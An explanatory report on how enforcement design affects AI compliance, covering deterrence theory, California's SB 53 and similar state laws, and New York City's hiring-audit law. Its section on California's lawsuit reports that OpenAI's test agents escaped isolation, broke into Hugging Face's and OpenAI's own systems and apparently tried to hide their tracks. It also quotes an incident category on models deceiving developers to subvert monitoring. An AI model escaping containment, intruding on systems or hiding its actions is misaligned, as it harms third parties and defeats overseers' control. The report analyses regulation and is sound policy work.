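# How enforcement design shapes what AI developers do to comply with the law

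## Enforcement design and the difference between paperwork and lower risk

Enforcement design is the set of rules that determine who can bring a case when a company breaks a law, what a court or agency can make the company pay or do, and what must happen before a case can start. Two statutes can impose identically worded duties but differ on all three points. A company deciding how much to spend on compliance therefore has good reason to read the enforcement clause first.

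Many AI laws require companies to produce documents. A frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, as defined by the law in question) may have to publish a safety framework, a document describing how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. A deployer, meaning an organisation that uses an AI system made by someone else, may have to commission an audit. An official can check in minutes that a framework or audit report exists, but finding out whether it has made anyone safer takes much longer and is sometimes impossible. Paper compliance means documents, notices and procedures that satisfy the wording of a law without lowering the risk it addresses. Risk reduction means a fall in the likelihood or severity of the harm.

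### Three designs and one refrigerator

A city might require restaurants to keep chilled food at or below 5 degrees Celsius and to log the temperature twice a day.

Under public-only enforcement, only a government body may act on violations. That body is the city's health department in this example, and often a state attorney general in American AI law. A customer who gets warm chicken can complain, but the department can ignore her. The number of cases depends on how many inspectors the city employs and what other work they have.

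A private right of action lets private parties sue over violations of the statute. Few diners would go to court over a cheap lunch, so the city might add statutory damages, a sum set by law that the restaurant owes for each violation, without proof of how much the customer lost. At $500 a meal, a lawyer who gathers a thousand diners has a case worth $500,000, even if none of them fell ill.

A cure period is a fixed time after notice in which a violator can fix the problem and avoid a penalty. A legislature can attach one to public enforcement or to private suits. For example, a health department finds that a restaurant's fridge is too warm, sends a letter and comes back in thirty days. The cure period may well get the fridge repaired, but it also brings the penalty for a first, fixable violation close to zero, so the owner loses little by waiting for the letter.

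### When a penalty deters

Economists usually start from a model of crime. Gary Becker, in *Crime and Punishment* (1974), an article that first appeared in 1968, assumed that a person commits an offence when its expected utility exceeds what he could get by using his time and resources some other way. Write Y for the income from the offence, f for the punishment in money, p for the probability of conviction and U for the utility of money. The expected utility of offending is

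p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

For someone indifferent to risk, utility is just money and the expression collapses to Y − pf. The offence stops paying once pf is at least as large as the gain, which gives the basic deterrence condition:

probability of a penalty × size of the penalty ≥ gain from violating

The left-hand side is the expected penalty.

A legal penalty can be far too small to deter violations. In an invented example, finishing a safety test that the law requires would delay a release and cost a developer 20 million dollars. If the developer skips the test, the chance of a penalty is 0.3, and the law caps the penalty at 1 million dollars, the ceiling for a violation of California's frontier AI law. The expected penalty is 0.3 million dollars. Deterring the developer would take a penalty of about 67 million dollars (20 million divided by 0.3). More investigators would not help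 much, because even if the state caught every violation, the developer would still save 19 million dollars by skipping the test.

The cap also prevents regulators from making up for rare detection with larger fines, an option Becker thought important. Catching offenders uses up police and courts, while a fine only moves money from one party to another. So if offenders are indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy is to catch very few of them and fine those few heavily, keeping the expected fine, pf, the same. If they dislike risk, the case for large, rare fines is stronger, because a given percentage increase in the fine deters more than the same percentage increase in the probability of being caught. If they enjoy risk, the probability matters more, and Becker thought the evidence on American felonies fit this case. But evidence on crimes such as burglary and car theft is a doubtful guide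 to how a company with a legal department would respond.

Where fines are large, weak detection can still undermine deterrence. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) runs a similar calculation for India's data protection statute, also with illustrative figures, and adds a term for lost reputation. The company in its example saves 100 million rupees a year by not complying and risks a penalty of 2.5 billion rupees plus another billion in lost reputation. Noncompliance becomes unprofitable once the joint probability of a breach and a sanction for it passes about 3 per cent. With stakes this large, the size of the fine hardly matters compared with the regulator's ability to detect a breach.

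The basic formula leaves out several consequences a company may face. A court can order it to withdraw a product, which may cost far more than a fine. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), an early proposal for regulating the most capable models, lists public naming of violators and exclusion from the market alongside fines. The company has to pay its lawyers even when it wins. Employees who joined because they care about safety may object, resign or go to the press. To close the gap in the invented example, these consequences would have to cost the developer about 66 million dollars each time the state imposed a penalty. Losses of that size are possible for a company with large customers to lose, but a press release from an attorney general is unlikely to cause them.

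### Regulation or liability

A government can penalise a company for breaking a rule, or it can let the company choose its own precautions and make it pay the people it injures. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983; published in the *Journal of Legal Studies* in 1984), Steven Shavell asked when each approach works better. His answer depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the party causing harm could pay for it, whether that party would be sued, and what each system costs to run.

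Liability tends to work better than regulation when a firm understands its risks better than the regulator does. If a restaurant owner knows her kitchen better than the health department does, a uniform rule may be too strict for her and too lax for her neighbour. Liability lets her choose her own precautions, knowing that she may have to compensate customers who get sick. Frontier developers know more about their models than any agency does, so liability looks attractive if this is the only factor considered.

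Liability, however, gives a company less reason to reduce risk when the possible harm exceeds what it could pay. A restaurant with $50,000 in the bank has no financial reason to care whether a food poisoning outbreak would cause $50,000 of harm or $5 million. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) applies this point to AI tools that give legal help, which often come from early-stage companies with limited funds. The largest developers have much more to lose, but the severe harms that frontier AI laws aim to prevent could exceed their assets too.

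It is also doubtful that a victim will sue. Someone with food poisoning often cannot tell which meal caused it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that harms from general-purpose AI are similarly hard to trace to particular design choices, that companies do not publish full information about how they manage risk, and that responsibility is spread over model developers, application builders, deployers and users. Even a victim who identifies the right defendant may find a limit on liability in the terms of service, and will need expensive experts to prove causation.

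Enforcing the law through courts costs little until somebody is hurt, whereas inspectors must be paid every month, but litigation is expensive once it begins. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Dean Ball estimates that roughly half of the money in American tort awards reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85 per cent in the federal vaccine injury programme. Most cases are dismissed or settled, so courts establish the facts in very few. Ball has a motive to emphasise the defects of tort law, because he proposes that developers certified by private bodies be protected from suits over customers' misuse. He does grant that courts can adapt to harms as they appear, which legislators writing in advance cannot do.

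The case for regulating frontier AI is that the possible harms are large and difficult to sue over, while the case against it is that the agency knows too little. An agency can learn more if it has technical capacity, meaning the staff, skills, tools and access to judge whether a company's technical claims are true. Anderljung and colleagues stressed that every form of administrative enforcement depends on adequate information, and suggested powers to demand records, inspect sites and require audits. Without such powers, the regulator learns only what the company chooses to tell it, and the company's superior knowledge becomes a reason to doubt the regulation.

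A private right of action under a statute mixes the two approaches. The diner with a 500-dollar claim is enforcing the city's temperature rule, whether or not she was ill. Statutory damages address Shavell's worry that nobody would sue, but they also create the opposite worry, that too many people would.

### Too many cases or too few

Becker and the economist George Stigler had proposed letting private firms catch offenders and keep the fines. William Landes and Richard Posner modelled such a system in *The Private Enforcement of Law* (working paper 1974, journal article 1975) and found that it would lead to too much enforcement.

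One of their examples shows why. A thief takes property worth 10 dollars and has a 1 in 100 chance of being caught, so a 1,000-dollar fine makes the expected penalty equal to the gain. The fine is a hundred times the value of the theft so that the state can get by with little policing. But a private enforcer who keeps the fine earns 1,000 dollars for each thief he catches, so he can profit even if he spends hundreds of dollars catching someone who stole 10. Other enforcers join in, the chance of being caught climbs well above 1 in 100, and society spends more on catching thieves than the thefts justify. Raising the fine would let an ideal public agency spend less on detection, but it leads private enforcers to spend more.

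The size of the excess depends partly on who can sue and how much of the fine they keep. In the model, reserving suits for victims reduces the excess without removing it. Taxing the enforcer's winnings also reduces it, but then the violator and enforcer both gain by settling quietly for less than the fine. Landes and Posner also saw that an offender can collect his own fine by turning himself in or having a friend do it. In the restaurant example, the owner's cousin could sue first and settle for a small sum.

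The usual reply is that real agencies enforce too little. This is consistent with the theorem, which compares private enforcement with an optimal public agency. Landes and Posner said plainly that preferring public enforcement would require a comparison with actual public enforcement. The detection rate of a health department with four inspectors and six thousand restaurants is set by its budget rather than by weighing social costs. Private suits that look excessive compared with an ideal department might still come closer to the right level of enforcement than the real department does. How close is an empirical question, and the answer could differ by statute.

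The profit motive may also affect which offences are pursued, as well as how many cases are brought. The basic model has a single type of offence. Where a statute creates many, enforcers should favour whichever is cheapest to prove. It is much cheaper, for example, to prove that a page of a restaurant's temperature log is blank than that its fridge was too warm last March. A restaurant facing such plaintiffs will keep excellent logs, but its fridges may be no colder.

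### How a structure becomes proof

The sociologist Lauren Edelman spent much of her career studying what happens after organisations set up visible compliance structures, mainly in response to American employment discrimination law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbade discrimination but left unclear what employers had to do to comply. Employers responded with equal opportunity offices, grievance procedures and written policies, which spread between organisations until they seemed like things any decent employer would have. Lawyers told clients that these structures would protect them in court, and then argued before judges that they should. Judges eventually began to treat having such structures as evidence that an employer had not discriminated. Edelman used the term "legal endogeneity" for this process, in which the organisations subject to a law end up defining what it means.

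*When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) tested the idea on a random sample of 1,024 federal opinions from 1965 to 1999. A judge counted as deferring if the opinion inferred non-discrimination from a structure without examining whether it worked. Deference grew over the period and was most likely when judges had to rule on things they could not observe, such as an employer's motives. *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) reports deference in 20 to 30 per cent of district court opinions in the 1970s and 1980s, and in over 35 per cent by 1999. In the appeals courts, the rate rose from zero before 1980 to almost 30 per cent by the mid-1990s.

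Employees were more likely to lose when judges deferred to an employer's structures, such as grievance procedures. The regression coefficients reported by Krieger and colleagues imply that each structure a judge deferred to without examining it cut the plaintiff's odds of even a partial win by about two thirds. A structure that a judge had examined and found adequate cut them by about 70 per cent, so an unexamined structure helped the employer nearly as much.

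Written opinions cannot show whether deference caused the result, since a judge who had already decided for the employer might mention the grievance procedure afterwards. This probably explains some of the association but is unlikely to explain all of it, because the association was strongest among liberal judges, who otherwise favoured plaintiffs. It also held when employers asked for judgment without a trial, a stage when courts may not draw inferences against the employee. Some of the structures were also effective. Research cited by Krieger and colleagues found that agreements with goals and timetables, for which someone would hold the employer to account, increased the number of women and minorities in management, while diversity training and networking programmes did little.

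Edelman's sociological account doesn't require anyone to be cynical, but the deterrence condition gives the same result for a cynical owner. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that repairing the fridge costs 5,000 dollars and the fine is 10,000. With a warm fridge and no log, the chance of a fine is 0.6. With a warm fridge and a fictitious log, it drops to 0.05, because the inspector only reads logs. The log costs 100 dollars of staff time and reduces the expected penalty by 5,500 dollars. Repairing the fridge would then reduce it by at most another 500, so the owner keeps the log and doesn't repair the fridge. The city could make the repair worthwhile by multiplying the fine by ten. It could also give the inspector a thermometer to check the fridge. The expected penalty would then stay at 6,000 dollars even with the log, so the repair would be worthwhile at the existing fine.

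Several papers describe the same gap in AI. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) argues that vendors can show visible signs of responsibility without reducing harm as those signs suggest. According to *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), companies have reason to meet the letter of the EU's AI Act to escape heavy fines but avoid its substance to save on compliance costs. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024) extends Edelman's argument from judges to regulators, who increasingly accept companies' compliance structures as evidence of compliance when the law sets no specific requirements.

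There is less evidence from inside companies. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a workshop in which practitioners ranked legal requirements by effort and impact. They ranked logging, performance monitoring and human oversight high on impact. They ranked technical documentation and formal risk management low, despite the work involved, and saw both as mainly for auditors and regulators. These are opinions from one workshop, and engineers may undervalue paperwork that helps someone else catch a mistake. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who build AI and calls for more research inside frontier developers, so it is hard to say how far these findings apply to the companies that frontier laws cover.

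### A ladder of evidence

Claims that a law "worked" can rest on very different facts. It helps to sort them by how close they come to the harm.

| Rung | In the restaurant | At an AI developer | What would establish it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A document exists | There is a temperature log | The company has published a safety framework | A copy of the document |
| A procedure is followed | Staff read the thermometer before writing in the log | Staff run the tests that the framework promises | Internal records, interviews, an inspection |
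| Conduct changes | The owner repairs the fridge or throws out the chicken | The company delays a release or adds a safeguard it would otherwise have left out | A comparison with what the company did before, or with companies outside the law |
| Harm falls | Fewer customers get food poisoning | Fewer or less severe incidents | Counts of the harm, with other causes ruled out |

Much of the available evidence about AI companies covers what they disclose, which is weak evidence of lower risk. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on promises they made in 2023. The average score was 53 per cent overall, but only 17 per cent for protecting model weights, the trained parameters a thief would need to copy a model. Eleven companies scored zero on that commitment. Because the scores are based on disclosures, a company could score zero despite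 having excellent security, or score well by describing a measure that its staff skip when they are busy.

A higher rung does not always depend on the ones below. An owner who fears a lawsuit may fix the fridge without ever starting a log. A change in conduct also does not guarantee less harm, since the food may have been going bad on the delivery truck. The top rung is also hard to reach for the dangers that most concern the lawmakers who write frontier AI laws. A city can count cases of food poisoning every year, but there are no yearly counts to compare for a catastrophe that has never happened. For those risks, the best available evidence will usually be a change in conduct, together with an independent reason to think the change makes the catastrophe less likely.

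## Frontier AI laws that only the attorney general can enforce

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the severe risks of the most capable AI models. In all three states, only the attorney general can sue a developer for breaking the safety rules. California's law has applied since January 2026, while the other two take effect on 1 January 2027. Most of the evidence on how this design works in practice therefore comes from California, and much of it concerns one company, OpenAI.

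### What the laws require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) covers any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of the duties fall on "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The law addresses "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The risk counts only if the model would contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

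A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten matters, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the security of model weights and the risks of models it uses internally. When the developer releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and explain how far outside evaluators took part. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must send the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

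Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the same office. If they discover that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. They may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

Illinois legislators took much of their Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, from California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed about seven weeks before the governor signed the bill in July, has the same revenue and computing thresholds as SB 53. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, as the RAISE Act does, and sends the report to the attorney general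 as well as the emergency agency. It also charges large developers for the cost of administering the law and requires yearly independent audits, which California's legislators had considered but dropped. The RAISE Act sets up an office within New York's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers.

### What a violation costs

In California, a large developer can owe up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The penalty applies if the developer fails to publish or send a compliant document, makes a misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its framework, fails to report an incident, or fails to follow its own framework. Late amendments reduced the maximum from $10 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. In New York and Illinois, the cap is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing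 State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* confirms both figures for the Illinois law as enacted.

A $1 million penalty is 0.2 per cent of yearly revenue for a company that only just counts as large, and a much smaller share for the biggest developers. A single penalty will often fail the deterrence condition. Several together might meet it, but SB 53 has no rule for counting violations. A developer that runs a model for ninety days without a safeguard promised in its framework may have committed one violation or ninety.

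The California penalty clause also applies only to large developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must report incidents and avoid misleading statements, but SB 53 sets no penalty for violating either requirement. This may matter little while few small companies can afford frontier training.

A bigger limitation is that the clause provides only for monetary penalties. It does not expressly let the attorney general ask a judge to order a developer to add a safeguard or hold back a model. In the May text of the Illinois bill, the emergency agency could impose penalties of $1,000 a day without going to court, but only for late fees and for missing or false disclosure statements, which give the company's name, addresses, owners and contacts.

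### Employees can sue over retaliation

SB 53 does allow one kind of private suit. A developer may not use a contract to stop a "covered employee" from disclosing, or punish one for disclosing, that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk or that the company has violated the law. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. She must first show that her disclosure probably contributed to the company's action against her. The company must then prove, by the higher standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action anyway. The judge can order temporary relief while the case continues, and the order stays in force even if the company appeals.

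The protection is narrow, however. It covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who discovers a problem outside her own job may not qualify. She would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves intact. The act protects covered employees who take their concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company. It does not protect disclosures to journalists or to the Office of Emergency Services, even though that office receives the incident reports. (The Illinois bill added that state's emergency agency to its list.) According to Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025), an employee who wins a case under the act can obtain only an injunction and attorneys' fees, not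 damages. A safety researcher who has found a better-paid job has little reason to bring such a case.

Illinois appears to offer whistleblowers less protection than California. The May text prohibited retaliation in almost the same words but included none of California's provisions on lawyers' fees, the burden of proof or temporary relief. It also disclaimed any private right of action, so an employee would probably have to sue under the state's existing Whistleblower Act.

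Even a strong retaliation suit enforces only an employment right. A judge who finds that a company fired a researcher for reporting a skipped test can give her job back but cannot, in that case, order the company to run the test. The whistleblower provisions are probably most valuable for the information they bring out, since almost everything else the state learns about a developer under SB 53 comes from the developer's management. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give the employee who made a report monthly updates, and share the disclosures with officers and directors each quarter, which makes it harder for directors to claim later that they didn't know about a problem.

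### Why vague promises are safer

SB 53 lets each company choose its own thresholds and safeguards instead of setting a required level of safety. The company describes them in its framework and faces a penalty if it doesn't follow them. Specific commitments are easier to enforce than vague ones, because a company that made a vague commitment can argue about whether it broke it.

Suppose one developer promises in its framework not to release any model with dangerous cyber capabilities until an outside team has spent 500 hours trying to defeat its safeguards. Another promises "testing appropriate to the level of risk". Both then release such a model after 50 hours of testing. The first has broken its promise, and the attorney general could prove it with a time sheet. To win against the second, the attorney general would have to persuade a judge that 50 hours was inappropriate, probably with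 expert witnesses on each side. Both developers exposed the public to the same risk, but the one that made the more useful promise is far more likely to pay a penalty.

Some provisions discourage vague frameworks. SB 53 requires a framework to "describe" the company's approach, so the attorney general could argue that an empty one does not comply. Customers and employees may also prefer a company that makes firm commitments. Some vagueness is reasonable, though, because methods for testing models change quickly and a precise rule can become useless within a year.

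A developer can also withdraw a precise promise it regrets. SB 53 lets a company change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material modification. Publication makes the withdrawal visible and possibly embarrassing, but the law doesn't require the justification to be good.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The problem came up within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it had rated "High" in cybersecurity capability under its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, complained that OpenAI had released the model without safeguards that the framework required at that level. Those safeguards were meant to protect against misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions.

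OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that combined high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It did not think GPT-5.3-Codex had that ability, and said it was confident that it had complied with the law.

No court has ruled on who was right. OpenAI's staff may well have intended its reading, since a model that cannot act alone for long has fewer chances to do damage. But OpenAI wrote the sentence, and when a watchdog complained, it offered an interpretation under which it had complied. SB 53's good-faith defence covers misleading statements but not failures to follow a framework, so honest confusion would not excuse a violation. The attorney general would still have to establish what the framework required, while the company that wrote it argued for its own reading.

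The Midas Project could publicise its complaint and bring it to the attorney general's attention, but it could not sue under SB 53. If the law had included a private right of action, a judge might have settled the meaning of OpenAI's framework by now, although OpenAI might also have responded by promising less in the next version.

A legislature could make vague drafting risky for developers by telling courts to read ambiguous clauses in safety frameworks against the company that wrote them, as courts often do with contracts. Companies could still make promises that are clear but very weak. To prevent this, the legislature would have to set a minimum standard of its own, which requires the technical knowledge it avoided needing by letting companies write the rules.

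### An intrusion outside the reporting rules

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an environment meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models.

An escape by experimental models that ends in an attack on another company sounds like the event for which a frontier AI law would require a report. SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and the intrusion does not fit the first three:

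- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to the weights of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm, which takes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

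Press accounts of the intrusion mention no deaths or injuries, and no damage approaching $1 billion. It is less clear whether the intrusion fits the fourth category. Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026) cites a BBC report that the agents tried to cover their tracks. But hiding from Hugging Face is different from deceiving OpenAI, and the developer is the first to judge whether there was "materially increased catastrophic risk." Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI filed one.

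The gap was partly deliberate. The California State Assembly analysis lists a late amendment that limited certain categories of incident to those that actually result in harm. Legislators had a reason for this, because developers see minor malfunctions all the time and reports about them could overwhelm an emergency office. But most of the evidence about the dangers that SB 53 addresses will come from near misses. An aviation regulator that heard only about fatal crashes would learn very little about how to prevent crashes.

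The timing rule has a further weakness, because the 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* recounts OpenAI's statement that it learned it had lost control of its agents only days later, when Hugging Face told it about the attack. A company with poor monitoring discovers fewer incidents and so has fewer to report. Similarly, the May text of the Illinois bill starts its 72 hours when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred.

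OpenAI made the intrusion public on 21 July and called for a stronger SB 53 in August. It may sincerely want a better law, prefer a single rule for the whole industry to an investigation of itself, or both, and it is hard to tell from outside.

### The state sues under older law

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, announced a formal investigation in September. On 30 September he served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a formal demand for information (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). On 16 November he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court.

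The complaint's title page cites California's Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance, but not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Under it, the state alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public by claiming to monitor its models robustly and test them in secure environments, while it removed protections from experimental models and continued despite evidence that its containment was too weak. Public nuisance law lets the state act against conduct that endangers or obstructs the public at large. Bonta argues that OpenAI's way of testing models threatens any computer connected to the internet.

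To show deception, the state can compare OpenAI's statements with its practice, as false advertising lawyers routinely do. The nuisance claim is harder to prove because the state has to show how dangerous the testing was, and OpenAI knows far more about that than Bonta's office does.

SB 53 appears to cover part of California's case against OpenAI. According to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI failed to put in place the continuous monitoring described in its own Preparedness Framework, and SB 53 expressly penalises developers that fail to comply with their own frameworks. Bonta has not publicly explained why he relied on older law instead, but the relief he wants suggests a reason.

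| | SB 53 | The suit of 16 November |
|---|---|---|
| Civil penalty | Up to $1 million per violation | $2,500 per violation for each defendant |
| Court order to change practices | Not provided for, except in employees' retaliation cases | Requested |
| Surrender of profits | Not provided for | Requested |
| What the state has to prove | A breach of one of the duties in the act | Unfair, unlawful or deceptive practice, or a danger to the public |

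A single violation of SB 53 can carry as large a penalty as 400 violations by one defendant under the Unfair Competition Law, so the state did not choose the older laws for the size of their penalties. The total penalty under the Unfair Competition Law depends on how the court counts violations. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted each of 80 losses as one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalty would be $400,000. If it instead counted one violation per defendant for every Californian who relied on a misleading statement about safety, and there were a million of them, the penalty would be $5 billion. These sums are illustrations, since the published accounts do not include the state's intended method of counting.

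An order to surrender profits also works differently from a capped fine, because the amount grows with the gain and a company cannot treat it as a fixed cost of doing business. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reported that Bonta wants OpenAI to give up whatever it earned from the practices he considers unlawful. Such an order still deters too little by itself, because a company that expects to be caught three times in ten keeps, on average, 70 per cent of what it gains. The profit from testing an unreleased model carelessly would also be difficult to calculate.

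Of the remedies in the suit, the court order may be the most valuable for safety, and it targets conduct most directly. A judge could require OpenAI to monitor its experiments or isolate them better, and could punish the company for contempt if it disobeyed.

### OpenAI's response

OpenAI disputes the state's account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. Bot Mutiny partly supports this point, citing BBC reporting that Anthropic, Meta and Google have described similar attacks by their own models. The argument is stronger on fairness than on law, because a common practice can still be deceptive or dangerous. Pusateri also said that most of the cases the company had identified were low in severity, with little or no impact.

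The two sides also disagree about whether OpenAI cooperated. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications with outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI says it has been transparent and responsive, and will continue to share information with his office. No court had ruled on any of this by 17 November, when Bot Mutiny published its summary, and neither the BBC nor the Guardian had reported OpenAI filing an answer to the complaint.

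Pusateri listed several steps OpenAI had taken since July: detailed technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards, and a framework for identifying when agents act against the company's instructions or goals. The reports and the framework are documents, and outsiders have little evidence of the stronger safeguards beyond the company's word. OpenAI also announced on 25 September that it was pausing the training of its most capable models. The pause ended on 1 October, according to Headwaters Wire's summary of the complaint. Pausing a training run is expensive and counts as a real change in conduct, but the pause lasted less than a week and it is unclear from the published accounts what OpenAI did during it.

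It is unclear how much of this California's enforcers caused. OpenAI took all the steps after an embarrassing public incident and before the state filed its suit. The pause came in the same month that Bonta announced his investigation, so fear of a case may have contributed. But the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, was also investigating several AI labs, and a legal nonprofit has brought a separate suit under California's computer crime law, which OpenAI calls completely without merit. OpenAI also had its own reasons to control its agents, since the state alleges that they broke into the company's internal systems too. Nobody can separate the investigation's effect from these other pressures, because no comparable company was free of them.

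### What the attorney general's office can find out

The complaint shows how much a public enforcer depends on the company it investigates. The state makes its factual allegations "on information and belief", the usual phrase for claims a plaintiff has reason to believe but does not know first-hand. Bonta argues that the extent of the violations is unknown because OpenAI has not been open about them. Even the figure of 80 losses of control came from OpenAI. One purpose of suing is to get more information, since the state can then demand internal records and question employees under oath, and a judge can penalise a company that withholds evidence.

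SB 53 itself gives the state few ways to check what a developer tells it. The Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports, but the act does not authorise the office to inspect a developer's premises, test a model or demand the records behind a risk summary. Developers may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must keep the unredacted version for five years, but SB 53 does not require them to hand it over. An investigator who wants it will usually need a subpoena, and OpenAI's alleged response to Bonta's subpoenas suggests that this can be slow.

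The office also needs people who can understand what it receives. Hirst and Hossain reported in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* that Bonta planned to hire an AI expert and some "investigative technologists" to help enforce California's new AI laws. Bonta and eight lawyers from his office appear on the complaint, so the state evidently has the legal staff for a large case. But a single AI expert would have trouble reconstructing what hundreds of agents did inside a system that the company built and controls. Consultants can help, but many of the people who know frontier models best work for the developers or hope to work for them.

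Other states may find this harder than California, which has the largest state economy in the country and many of the developers within its borders. Illinois chose to fund its emergency agency's work through fees on large developers, which protects the agency from budget cuts, but the attorney general brings the cases. New York's new office could become a source of expertise if the state staffs it well, but it cannot really be tested until the RAISE Act takes effect.

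The shortage would become more pressing if Bonta won the case. If a judge orders OpenAI to keep adequate safeguards on its experiments, someone will have to keep assessing whether they are adequate. Bonta's office would again rely on information from OpenAI, unless the court appoints an outside monitor with access to the company's systems.

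## New York City's audit law for hiring algorithms

New York City has enforced a law on hiring algorithms since July 2023, so companies' responses to it have a longer record than their responses to any frontier AI law. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) bars employers from screening applicants or candidates for promotion with an automated tool unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. Employers must publish a summary of the results. At least ten business days before using the tool, they must also tell candidates who live in the city that they will use it and which qualifications and characteristics it will assess.

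The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law. A first violation costs up to $500 and later ones between $500 and $1,500, with no grace period to fix a violation before being fined. Each day of using an unaudited tool is a separate violation, so one tool could cost an employer about half a million dollars a year. Failing to notify a candidate is also a separate violation. If the city counted a violation for every applicant, an employer that screened 10,000 New Yorkers without notice could owe close to $15 million. These penalties could deter employers, but only if employers expect the city to impose them.

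### How an employer decides whether the law applies

An employer that buys a résumé-scoring tool has to answer four questions:

1. Is the job based at an office in the city, at least part of the time, or is it a remote job attached to one?
2. Will the tool assess people who have applied for a specific job or are up for promotion? Searching a bank of old résumés for people to invite does not count.
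3. Does the tool use machine learning or a similar technique to produce a "simplified output", such as a score, ranking or recommendation? Software that only transcribes interviews does not count.
4. Does that output "substantially assist or replace" human discretion?

An outsider could reasonably guess the first three answers from the job advertisement and the vendor's brochure, but the fourth depends on how the employer uses the tool internally. Under DCWP's rules, a tool meets this test only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways.

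Suppose two banks buy the same hiring tool. The first gives the tool's score a weight of 40 per cent, and gives experience and a recruiter's opinion 30 per cent each. It needs an audit because the score counts for more than any other factor. The second bank weights all three equally, so it doesn't need an audit, even though the two banks may reject nearly all the same people. Most recruiters do not use explicit weights, and one who glances at the score before she reads the résumé may not know how much it influenced her.

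The law firm Gibson Dunn noted in *10 Ways NYC AI Discrimination Rules May Affect Employers* that the definition appears to let employers skip the audit if they use a tool outside the listed circumstances. An employer that decides its use is exempt does not have to report that decision to DCWP or publish its reasons. It can reach the decision honestly, by having its lawyers read the rule and ask recruiters whether they consider other factors.

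### What the audit measures

The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two. In an example from DCWP's rules, a résumé-screening tool selected 412 of 797 white applicants, the highest rate of any racial group, and 170 of 390 Black applicants.

Selection rate for white applicants: 412 ÷ 797 = 51.7%

Selection rate for Black applicants: 170 ÷ 390 = 43.6%

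Impact ratio for Black applicants: 43.6 ÷ 51.7 = 0.84

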